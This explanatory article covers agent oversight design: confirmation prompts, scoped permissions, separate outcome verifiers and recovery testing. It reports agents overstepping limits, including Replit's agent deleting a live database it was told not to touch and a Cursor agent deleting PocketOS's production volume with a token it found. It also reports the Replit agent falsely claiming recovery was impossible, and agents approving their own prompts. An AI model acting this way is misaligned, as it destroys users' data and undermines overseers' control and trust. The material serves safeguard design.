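Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of an agent's requests if 2% were wrong.

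The share of dangerous requests that people stop is much more informative. Hyrax, a software blog, reported that Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) in a test. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline.

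### When a prompt is worth the interruption

A developer can estimate how much time a confirmation prompt saves by multiplying the chance that the action is wrong, the chance that the person notices, and the time lost to the error. Suppose that 2% of an agent's actions are wrong, that the person catches 30% of the errors, and that answering takes 5 seconds. If an error wastes 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, asking saves an expected 0.02 × 0.30 × 1,800 = 10.8 seconds, which is more than the 5 seconds it takes to answer. If undo reduces the time lost to one minute, asking saves only 0.36 seconds, so the prompt wastes more than 4.6 seconds on average.

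| Situation | Chance of catching an error | Cost of an error | Expected saving | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No undo | 30% | 30 minutes | 10.8 s | 5 s |
| Undo available | 30% | 1 minute | 0.36 s | 5 s |
| No undo, reviewer as good as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 30 minutes | 4.9 s | 5 s |
| No undo, same reviewer after 50 prompts | 5% | 30 minutes | 1.8 s | 5 s |
| No undo, prompt that forces attention | 60% | 30 minutes | 21.6 s | 9 s |

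With the original figures, a prompt is worthwhile if an error loses the user more than about 14 minutes. The last row assumes that a more demanding prompt doubles the chance of catching an error and takes four seconds longer to answer. The extra time is worthwhile here but wouldn't be for an action the user can undo.

The calculation leaves out the fact that each unnecessary prompt makes the person less attentive to the next one. Removing prompts for reversible actions therefore also makes the remaining prompts more effective. The calculation also treats every loss as lost time. The harm from a leaked medical record can't sensibly be measured in minutes, so a developer should require approval for actions that risk this kind of harm, whatever the calculation's result.

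### Timing checks in a long task

In many tasks, such as filling a shopping cart, the agent can repeat steps, so the designer has to decide how often the person should check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found a recurring sequence. The person checks the result, looks through the steps to find the error, and tells the agent how to correct it. The agent then redoes the work from that step. Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected time for this sequence.

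If the person last verified step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected remaining time is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c*(*j*) + *P*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*i*, *m*) × [*D*(*i*, *m*) + *r*(*m*) + *R*(*m*, *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* that could be the first wrong one. The terms are:

- *c*(*j*): the time the person needs to check the result after step *j*
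- *P*(*i*, *j*): the probability that every step since *i* is correct
- *V*(*j*): the expected time still needed after a verified step *j*, with the best choice of later checks
- *F*(*i*, *m*): the probability that step *m* is the first wrong one
- *D*(*i*, *m*): the time to look through the steps from *i* + 1 to *m*
- *r*(*m*): the time to explain the correction
- *R*(*m*, *j*): the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*

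The program starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each step.

In a simplified case, an agent needs 16 steps of 10 seconds each, and a person can check its work once, after step 8. If the agent has made an error by then, the check saves it from redoing the second half, which takes 80 seconds. At 93% accuracy per step, the chance of such an error is 44%, so the check saves about 35 seconds on average. At 99.5% accuracy, the chance is about 4% and the average saving is 3 seconds, probably less than the check itself takes. More accurate agents therefore need fewer checks of this kind.

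The model has four stated assumptions:

1. There is a clear difference between a right and a wrong result.
2. The person doesn't know the task well enough to jump straight to the error.
3. An error makes all later steps wrong until someone corrects it.
4. Once the person has verified a step, all earlier steps count as correct.

It also assumes that the person always recognises a wrong result at a checkpoint, but participants in the researchers' own preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model counts only time, so it treats an email to the wrong client as a step the agent can redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy. An application that uses the schedule should add a fixed check before each irreversible step.

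In a test of the model, 48 participants supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them to a single check at the end. Time fell by about 29% for errors early in a task and 2% for errors in the middle, but rose by 4.5% for late ones.

The saving is probably smaller in practice because every run in this comparison contained an error, and intermediate checks only add time to a run without one. The simulated agents were also unreliable by current standards. Only about a third of the tasks would finish without an error at the accuracy the researchers assumed.

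The result for early errors is a good reason to let the person review the plan before the agent starts. People also seem to take plans more seriously than permission prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This may be partly because a plan contains more to disagree with, but a plan is also closer to what the person asked for and so easier to judge than a shell command.

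### Approving a scope instead of a tool

An "Always Allow" button is the quickest way to reduce prompts, but it usually applies to a whole tool. Someone who clicks it for a file search in a sales folder may also be allowing the agent to search their entire home directory. ConLeash, a system Li and colleagues built for MCP tools, instead offers permissions of different scope, such as a single file or everything in its parent folder.

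ConLeash describes each call by what it reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes. If the call stays within the approved limits on all four, it runs without a prompt; otherwise, ConLeash asks the user again. Users can also set rules that later approvals can't override, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". ConLeash tracks sensitive data even when the agent transforms it, so the agent can't get around this rule by compressing a file before sending it.

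In a comparison with 16 participants, people chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with ordinary tool-level prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls through under existing permissions, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. ConLeash's lasting permissions had limits, so people got another chance to object when the agent went beyond them. Using lasting permissions more often isn't safer in itself.

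Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions, containing 1,435 tool calls, through different approval systems. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. Tool-level "Always Allow" detected none, and Claude Code's auto mode stopped 6. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted another project's folder, and auto mode allowed it because deleting local files isn't unusual.

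This is consistent with the 89% that Anthropic's classifier achieved, because the two tests measured different things. The classifier checks for commands that are dangerous in themselves, while ConLeash checks for calls that exceed the user's permission, many of which are harmless. Li and colleagues also defined a boundary crossing in their own system's terms, which gives ConLeash an advantage. A harness could reasonably use both systems.

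ConLeash still relies on a language model to describe each call, which takes 4.69 seconds on average, and the description is sometimes wrong. An experiment by Yan, cited by Salerno and colleagues, also provides evidence against relying heavily on rules that users write in advance. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants had written themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. When writing the rules, participants mostly chose "ask", which brought the prompts back. Offering users a narrow permission when a real request comes up therefore seems better than making them fill in a policy beforehand.

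A harness shouldn't automatically widen permissions just because someone has clicked "Allow" many times. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference, and that a system learning from those clicks could turn approvals given out of fatigue into permanent permissions.

Refusals need a scope too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusal. A prompt could offer two refusals: "Not this way", which lets the agent look for an alternative, and "Don't do this at all", which rules out the outcome. The harness would then have to enforce the broader refusal through permissions.

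### What the prompt should show

People can judge an effect more easily than a command. In this made-up example, a user has asked an agent to send the September figures to the sales team.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Where the harness gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "You asked: send the September figures to the sales team" | The user's own words |
| Effect | "Emails september.xlsx, which has 3 sheets: Sales, Targets, Salaries" | The tool call and the file |
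| Recipients | "12 people, including 1 outside your company: Jonas Berg, Nordkap Ltd" | The address list and the company directory |
| Way back | "Nobody can recall this email once it goes out" | The tool's reversibility class |
| Choices | "Send Sales sheet to 11 colleagues", "Send all to 12 people", "Don't send" | Narrower versions of the same call |

A prompt that said "Allow send_email?" would have hidden both the salaries and the outside recipient. Showing the request next to the effect lets the user compare the two without having to remember what they asked for an hour ago. Unusual facts belong at the top, since few people will open a link to find them.

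The harness should take these facts from the actual call or the application, not from the agent's description. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the agent's description and the actual call or application. One agent reported clicking 4 July as a travel date, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. If the prompt includes the agent's reason for the action, it should label the reason as the agent's, because a malicious web page may have influenced that reason.

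Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can reverse an action and how. This label has to be accurate because reading "You can undo this" encourages people to approve quickly, so a wrong label would do more harm than no label.

When the harness can't predict a script's effects, it can run the script on staged files and leave the changes for the final review. If the script could also send data over the network, the confirmation prompt should show that its effects are unknown. The safest default is to run it without network access.

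An approval should cover only what the person saw. If the agent adds a recipient to an email or edits its attachment afterwards, the harness has to prompt the person again. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless draft and send something else.

### Who answers the prompt

If an application shows its confirmation as an ordinary dialog on a screen the agent controls, the agent can click "Allow" itself as one more step in the task, and the dialog then provides no protection. The agent doesn't have to be malicious to do this, since clicking the button is usually how to finish the task. The application can't reliably detect it, because the agent's click may arrive as a normal mouse event.

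Consent must come through a channel that only the person can use. YoloFS, for example, doesn't let the agent commit its own staged changes. For actions in other software, the harness can show the request in its own window, outside the screen the agent controls, or send it to the person's phone. An operating system can show the request on a protected screen that ordinary programs can't operate. For large payments, a fingerprint or a physical security key gives stronger evidence that a person was there.

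The agent must not be able to reach the confirmation channel by any other route either. An emailed code doesn't help if the agent can read the mailbox, nor does a phone prompt if the phone's notifications also appear in the agent's browser. Saved permissions need the same protection, because an agent that can edit the settings file can grant itself any permission. Developers can test this by giving an agent a task that needs approval in a test environment, leaving the prompt unanswered, and checking whether the action goes ahead.

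People also need to be able to recognise a genuine request. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues built their imitation Windows dialogs, including the translucent window borders, from ordinary web code. An attacker could use the same method to trick a user into approving something or typing in a password. Showing real requests only in a phone app or on a protected screen makes this harder. Designers using polymorphic warnings can still vary the layout of the message to keep people's attention, but they should always show it in that same place.

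## Detecting a mistake and carrying out the recovery

Some errors get through even when only the person can answer a confirmation prompt, because people approve wrong actions and a sensible harness doesn't prompt them for most actions. Undo can repair these errors only if someone notices them before the saved state expires. Replit, a service for building and hosting apps with an AI agent, keeps seven days of history for an app's live database by default. If the agent deletes the customers' phone numbers and the owner first needs one eight days later, the history no longer contains them.

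An agent that makes an error can't be relied on to flag it. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, most agents carried on as if nothing had happened. Something other than the agent therefore has to compare the result with the request.

### Checking the outcome separately from the agent

TaskVM, the prototype in *Task-State Governance* (October 2026), keeps three records for each task. The desired state lists what the agent should bring about, such as a briefing on Wednesday. The preserved state lists what must stay the same, such as a paid flight. The observed state is what the applications currently show on the screen. A task counts as finished only if the observed state satisfies both the desired and preserved states. An agent that moves the briefing as asked but also changes the flight has failed.

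A separate verifier makes this comparison from new screenshots, without seeing the acting agent's reasoning. It also looks for evidence that the agent made the change, so that a value that was already correct isn't credited to the agent. In the experiments, the verifier and the agent both used GPT-5.6-sol, so the verifier could still misread a screen in the same way as the agent.

The preserved state protects only what someone has included in it. A user who asks for new page numbers is unlikely to add that the agent shouldn't delete their syllabus. For file tasks, a better default is to treat everything outside the request as preserved and report any change to it, starting from a list of changed files like the one YoloFS produces.

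When a user asks for a rollback, TaskVM first shows which steps it can restore and which effects it can't compensate for. It locks and labels irreversible items so the user doesn't mistake a partial rollback for a complete one.

The researchers compared TaskVM with an agent that acted directly and another that wrote a plan first. All three used the same model on the same 36 tasks.

| Measure | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
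|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that met every requirement | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Average share of requirements met | 87% | 76% | 74% |
| Successful restorations of an earlier state | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Average time per task | 9.2 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

The direct agent often stopped before a web page had saved its changes, and the planning agent sometimes altered neighbouring fields. Separate checking is well suited to catching both errors. But a lead of three tasks out of 36 could easily be due to chance, and TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. The restoration result mainly shows the value of having a restore command, because the other two agents didn't have one.

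In a second study, 37 people supervised recorded agent runs, once through TaskVM and once through a chat window. On seven-point scales, they rated their trust at 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with chat, and their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat. Eleven people used TaskVM's rollback a total of 17 times, while two people rolled back through chat a total of four times. Most TaskVM rollbacks happened in tasks that didn't call for one. The median time to intervene was 85 seconds with TaskVM and 66 with chat, but this difference wasn't statistically reliable.

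People trusted TaskVM more than chat but did not get better results with it. By the end of a scored intervention, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with the two interfaces had been independent, about nine people would have succeeded with both, so the way the study assigned tasks may have influenced these results. Extra trust is a risk if it leads people to check less, so tests of a recovery interface should measure whether people repair errors with it.

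Fourteen of the participants returned to try TaskVM with a live model on their own tasks. They rated the workload at 15.5 out of 100, but they had no other interface for comparison, and they had found TaskVM much easier than chat in the earlier study. Four described problems with the model's execution, such as repeated actions and retry loops. Two wanted TaskVM to save checkpoints automatically where a failure was likely.

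TaskVM's verifier can check only what appears on the screen. A booking page may show the new date even though the airline hasn't processed the refund. An app developer can check more by querying the application's own records, and a harness can query the airline's system for the refund's status.

### What the Replit agent said about rollback

Once someone notices an error, they need to know whether they can reverse it. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The agent had been told to change nothing, and the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

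Lemkin then asked about getting the data back. According to his post of 19 July, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent replied that rollback didn't support databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed all versions. Lemkin continued, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Stack notes that he didn't publish the entire sequence of events, so the public record of the agent's wording comes from his posts. But a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had "hallucinated" the impossibility, and that Replit's checkpoints had reversed the deletion.

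The correct answer was already in Replit's public quick-start guide, which, as The Stack pointed out, described a rollback that included database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups but answered anyway. Replit later made the agent search the documentation. It also began separating the database the agent works on from the one customers use, which does more to prevent a repeat.

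Searching the documentation is an improvement, but it can't tell the agent what is recoverable in a particular case. Replit's current documentation shows why:

- Rolling back to a checkpoint now restores the development database and never touches the live one. An agent that repeated the answer Lemkin should have received in 2025 would be wrong today.
- The live database has a separate history, which the owner can set to as little as six hours or turn off.
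- If someone has changed the database's credentials, the history from before the change may not be viewable.

Only the system that keeps the history has these facts about a given database, so it should report the recovery status to the user and, through a tool call, to the agent. In this made-up example, an agent deletes customer records at 13:58 on a Monday, and the owner notices on Thursday.

| Recovery status | Answer from the system |
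|---|---|
| Can the earlier state be restored? | Yes, to 13:57 on Monday |
| Until when? | 13:57 next Monday |
| What would a full restore replace? | All data in the live database, including 212 orders placed since the deletion |
| What would it leave unchanged? | The app's code and any emails already sent |
| Who can start it? | The owner and two editors |

The agent can pass this on, but the user should also be able to see it in a window whose contents the agent doesn't write. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge the agent's account, but many users wouldn't know there was anything to challenge.

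The line about the 212 orders matters because restoring the live database on Replit replaces all its current data. Afterwards, the owner can restore it to an even earlier time but not to a later one, so a hasty restore can do more damage than the deletion. Replit also offers a read-only view of the database at an earlier time. The owner can use it to find the missing records and, if there are only a few, add them back without changing the orders. Before a full restore, the owner should save a copy of the current data.

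Data and code also need separate restores on Replit. If the agent changed both, restoring only the database could leave new code running on old tables.

### Choosing a repair

There is often more than one way to repair the damage, and people disagree about which is best. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 230 raters written descriptions of accidents caused by agents, each with two recovery plans. The raters compared 1,130 pairs. They scored each plan on eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness, side effects and respect for the user's choices, and then picked the better one.

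They generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent a repetition. The choice also depended on context. In scenarios about mental health support, for example, communication and the user's autonomy had more influence.

Two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues interpret this as a real difference in values, though some raters may have found the long descriptions hard to judge. Either way, an agent that picks the most popular plan will often pick one that its own user wouldn't have chosen.

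The same researchers built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has to clean up harm that has already occurred. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet with sensitive employee data in a public channel instead of the accounting team's private one. A good recovery deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right place and tells the people affected. The tasks cover lost access, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security. Each starting situation appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50.

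The researchers tested three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. One acted directly. The other two drafted ten plans, and a second model chose among them. In one version, the second model followed a written version of the eight criteria; in the other, it was trained on the raters' choices. Human judges then compared complete recoveries in pairs. The trained version scored 120 Elo points above the direct agent and 45 above the one with written criteria. On this scale, which is also used in chess, those leads mean that judges would prefer the trained version to the direct agent about 67% of the time and to the one with written criteria about 56% of the time.

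These gains are in human preference, and BackBench doesn't separately measure how much of the damage each agent repaired. It also assumes that someone has already detected the harm. Preference is a reasonable guide when several plans would work, but a plan people prefer can still be insufficient. For example, if an agent has leaked a password, deleting the message is fast and targeted, but someone still has to change the password.

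Because users disagree, a product should offer them the choice when time allows. In the database example, the options could be "Add back the 40 missing customers" and "Restore everything to Monday 13:57 and lose 212 orders". If the harm is still growing, the harness should stop the agent and block its access before asking, because these steps are usually easy to reverse.

### Checking that the earlier state is really back

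A screen can look right after a recovery while something behind it is still wrong. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, give the example of a changed configuration file that leaves the screenshot identical. Their test framework, ReTRACE (October 2026), therefore also asks whether the recovered system behaves like the original. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, then a recovered state *s*′ matches the target *s* for the next action when:

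*T*(*s*′, *a*) = *T*(*s*, *a*)

The definition extends to a whole sequence of later actions. In practice, ReTRACE works like this:

1. An agent completes a task, and the framework replays the same actions three times. It keeps the run only if every replay succeeds, so that a later failure is unlikely to be random.
2. It picks a point in the middle of the run as the target and replays the actions up to there.
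3. A second agent, based on the same model, deliberately does something wrong. The short tests normally use one wrong step and the long tests up to five. The framework keeps the case only if the error makes the task's final check fail.
4. The agent under test gets a limited number of steps to recover.
5. The framework compares the screen with the target and replays the rest of the original run. The recovery counts only if the screens match almost exactly and the task then succeeds.

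Both comparisons are necessary. When they disagreed, the screenshot comparison matched human judgment 61.2% of the time and the replay 38.8%, but requiring both matched it 81.2% of the time. Even together they can miss leftover damage, such as a stray deletion in another folder, because the final check covers only the task.

Bang and colleagues tested five models. The "unprompted" columns show how often each model returned to the target state on OSWorld's desktop tasks without being told to recover. The last two columns come from a separate experiment, in which a detector monitored whole tasks for errors and triggered a recovery.

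| Model | Unprompted, up to 2 steps | Unprompted, up to 10 steps | Tasks completed without recovery | Tasks completed with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (computer use) | 17.9% | 5.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% |

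The unprompted recovery rates are low partly because of how recovery is defined. An agent that corrects a wrong heading and moves on to the next step hasn't returned to the target state, so it fails the test even though the user would be satisfied. This may also explain why three of the models did worse with more steps, since they had more time to move past the target state. But the agents' written reasoning bore little resemblance to recovery instructions, which suggests they seldom tried to go back.

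Explicit instructions to return to a given state raised the recovery rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the Linux and Windows tests. The agents could therefore have recovered more often than they tried to. Companies have released stronger models since, so the rates in the table are probably out of date. A harness can still use this finding by saving a screenshot and a record of the steps at each checkpoint, and giving both to the agent when instructing it to recover.

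With recovery, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B completed slightly more whole tasks, while EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed fewer. Each figure is the average of only two runs, and the runs varied by up to about four points, so some of these differences may be noise. But the losses also have a plausible cause, since EvoCUA-32B rarely restored the right state and additional attempts more often took it further off course.

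Two cases show how a failed recovery leads to new errors. In one, the mouse pointer was still over the button for right alignment, so the agent clicked the button without first selecting the text. In the other, a terminal window covered the screen, but the agent tried to scroll through a list of fonts as if the list were still open. In both cases, the harness had reported after the attempted recovery that the environment was back in its earlier state. It should report this only after a check confirms it, and otherwise describe what is different.

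If the product has a tested restore command, the harness should use it instead of having the agent undo the change by clicking through the interface. Similarly, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that agents can plan and track the work, but a fixed script should carry out critical changes.

### A recovery test for a product

ReTRACE tests the agent's ability to recover, but a product team also has to test its own undo, history and instructions. The table lists suggested errors to inject into a hypothetical notes application that shares folders and emails reminders.

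| Error type | Error to inject | Hidden state to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Archive a note instead of renaming it | Reminders attached to the note |
| Mode error | Rename the notes in last year's folder instead of this year's | Links that use the old names |
| Lapse | Move a shared folder without restoring its sharing settings | Who can open the folder |
| Mistake | Delete 40 notes that the user wanted to archive | Earlier versions and permanent-deletion dates |
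| Duplicate after a timeout | Email the same reminder twice | The log of outside effects |

Nobody can unsend the duplicate email. The product passes that test if it plainly tells the user this, sends at most one correction and doesn't send the reminder a third time.

For each error, the team can follow the same procedure:

1. Make two identical copies of the application with realistic data and a test mail server that can't reach real people.
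2. In the first copy, have a script make the error through the agent's account. A script makes the same error every time, which a model might not.
3. Make the same later edits in both copies, one to an unrelated note and one to a note that the error affected.
4. Wait for the product's normal checks, or a tester who doesn't know what the error is, to notice it. Record how long this takes.
5. Ask someone who didn't build the product to recover using only its documentation and the recovery status that the system reports. They should disregard the agent's account of what is possible.
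6. Compare the two copies.

The second copy never had the error but does have the later edits, so it shows what the first should now look like. This avoids the trap in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, where a perfect return to the original state erased someone's later work. The comparison has four parts:

- **The effect is gone.** Every note has the right name, content and location.
- **Later work survives.** The unrelated edit is intact. For the affected note, the product has either kept the edit or shown a conflict for a person to resolve.
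- **Hidden state matches.** Permissions, links, versions and scheduled jobs are the same in both copies. The team should then perform the same actions in both, as ReTRACE does. For example, the next reminder should go out once, to the same people.
- **The time is acceptable.** The team should set separate limits in advance for noticing the error and for repairing it. A ten-minute restore doesn't help if people typically notice the error after eight days and the history lasts seven.

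The team should repeat the test just before the history expires and again just after, when the system should report that it can no longer restore the data. The team should also test with a database as large as a real customer's, because a restore that takes seconds with 41 notes may take hours with millions.

One successful recovery per error type isn't much evidence. If 30 independent runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, which is practical for a scripted restore but not for tests that need a new person each time. The team can run the technical checks automatically with every release and use human testers only when the interface or instructions change.

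## Dividing the work among platforms, app developers and agent builders

A recovery test can show that a safeguard is missing, but not who should have built it. The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 is a useful example, because the company, its hosting service and the makers of its coding agent could each have prevented the loss.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder published Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone had recovered the data. Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its side after the recovery, through Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

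1. On 24 April, the date in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The harness was the code editor Cursor, and the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
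3. It looked for a credential and found a Railway token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's programming interface (API). The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production database, the one PocketOS's customers were using.
5. The same request took the volume's backups with it. Abdelwahab writes that it made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard.

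Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could reach was three months old, so Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect cars. Railway then recovered the data from off-site "disaster backups", which it keeps in case of hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that PocketOS had its data back two days later.

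Some later reports name the wrong companies, which sends readers to the wrong one for a remedy. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used an Amazon Web Services key and then searched for the backups separately. But Crane and Railway both published the same single command, which goes to Railway's own address with a Railway token. Mallett writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, while Crane treats them as separate vendors.

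Crane and Railway disagree about how far Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, says that a user can narrow a project token to one environment, and says that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope. Both may be partly right. The three kinds of token limit where a token works, but nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that they limit what it can do there. If Crane needed to manage the production site's domains, even a token for production alone could probably have deleted the production volume. Railway also concedes that its process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of scope obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

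| Party | What it could have done | What it said | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway (host) | Delay deletions through the API, as its dashboard already did; steer users to narrower tokens | The API carried out a valid request, but destructive actions should have undo | Keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours whatever the route, and delays deleting backups; promised to review token creation |
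| Cursor (harness) | Pause the command; stop the agent using a credential that nobody gave it for the task | Its documentation, as Crane quotes it, advertised guardrails against destructive commands | Neither account mentions a change |
| Anthropic (model) | Train the model to ask before deleting something outside the request | Neither account quotes a response | Neither account mentions a change |
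| PocketOS (customer) | Keep the token off the disk; keep a recent backup with another provider | It wouldn't have stored the token if it had known what the token could do | Worked with Railway on better tooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* |

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Explanations that models write afterwards are weak evidence of what caused an action. The rule it quoted is more informative, because it forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Crane says the project also had its own safety rules. None of these instructions could block a request to Railway, however the model interpreted them.

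*Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, had already given the company a warning. Another customer asked to recover a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The difference between the API and the dashboard was therefore documented behaviour. The reply may have been too pessimistic if the disaster backups also covered that customer's volume.

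Afterwards, Crane first demanded a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway chose a delay instead. A delay seems the better default for this API, because automated deployment scripts also delete volumes, and nobody is present to confirm when they run. With a delay, the scripts run as before, and a person who notices a mistaken deletion within two days can reverse it.

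### Four tests for assigning a duty

Four questions help assign a duty to platforms, app developers or agent builders: who knows what the action will do, who can prevent or reverse it most easily, who profits from the activity, and who can be held to the duty. The party that caused an error isn't necessarily the one that should have to prevent the next one.

Each party can be given duties only for what it can know, and in the PocketOS incident no party had all the relevant information. Railway's systems recorded which environment the volume belonged to, but Railway couldn't know that the agent was supposed to be working in staging. Cursor had the task and the text of the command, including the word "volumeDelete", but would have had to look up the volume's environment. PocketOS knew how much its customers depended on the database, but learned of the deletion only afterwards.

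The question of which party can avoid a loss most cheaply comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued that accident law should aim to minimise the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them, while also keeping down the cost of running the legal system. The loss should therefore generally fall on that party, the "cheapest cost avoider", which then has a reason to take exactly those precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent.

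Suppose a host has 10,000 customers, and mistaken deletions cost them €200,000 a year in total. The figures are invented.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Losses that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| The host delays every deletion | €30,000 | €20,000 | €50,000 |
| Every customer pays €100 for an outside backup | €1,000,000 | €10,000 | €1,010,000 |

Here the host is the cheapest cost avoider, although it made none of the errors. If only 200 of the customers had anything to lose and knew it, their backups would cost €20,000 and the total would fall to €30,000. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test for cases where nobody can measure these costs in advance, asking which party is in the best position to compare them and act on the comparison. A host can count mistaken deletions across thousands of customers, while a small company may not see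 one until it loses all its data.

The idea fits less well where two precautions work only together. A 48-hour delay doesn't help a customer who learns of the deletion on the third day. PocketOS noticed at once because its service stopped, but the loss of a volume of old invoices may go unnoticed for months. The host therefore has to tell the customer about the deletion as well as delay it, and the customer has to read the message.

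Whether a company profits from agents affects its incentives as well as what is fair to ask of it. Crane points out that Railway was promoting a server for AI agents the day before the accident. A company that earns money whenever agents use its service, and pays nothing when they destroy something, will tend to spend too little on safeguards.

A duty also has to fall on someone who can be made to perform it. PocketOS dealt directly with Railway and Cursor. The rental firms dealt with PocketOS, and the drivers waiting for their cars had never heard of any of these three companies. Some volunteers who publish an agent as free software have no contract with its users and no money to pay for a loss, so a duty placed only on agent builders would leave gaps.

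### The case for platforms

A platform's safeguard works whichever agent sends the request, and it doesn't depend on the model understanding anything. Railway's delay covers Cursor and every rival agent, as well as tired engineers, badly written scripts and thieves with stolen tokens. Railway also introduced it within days for all its customers at once, because the dashboard already had the mechanism. Getting every agent builder to learn that `volumeDelete` and the equivalent commands at every other host are dangerous would take far longer and never be complete.

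But a platform can only protect the things it can recognise. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer had run a command inside the database that deleted a group of tables and whatever depended on them, and asked for the same rescue that PocketOS had received. A Railway employee replied that these were "two very different scenarios", because the agent at PocketOS had deleted the volume through Railway's API, while this customer's volume was still there. To the host, a command that empties a database looks much like any other write, and reversing it would require frequent snapshots of every customer's data.

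Platforms also make errors. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google's cloud service deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. Google's copies in other regions didn't stop the deletion, and the fund kept its data only because it also had a backup with another company. In May 2026, Google Cloud took Railway itself offline by blocking its account. Customers therefore still have reason to keep a backup elsewhere, even when the platform has a duty to keep copies.

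### The case for app developers

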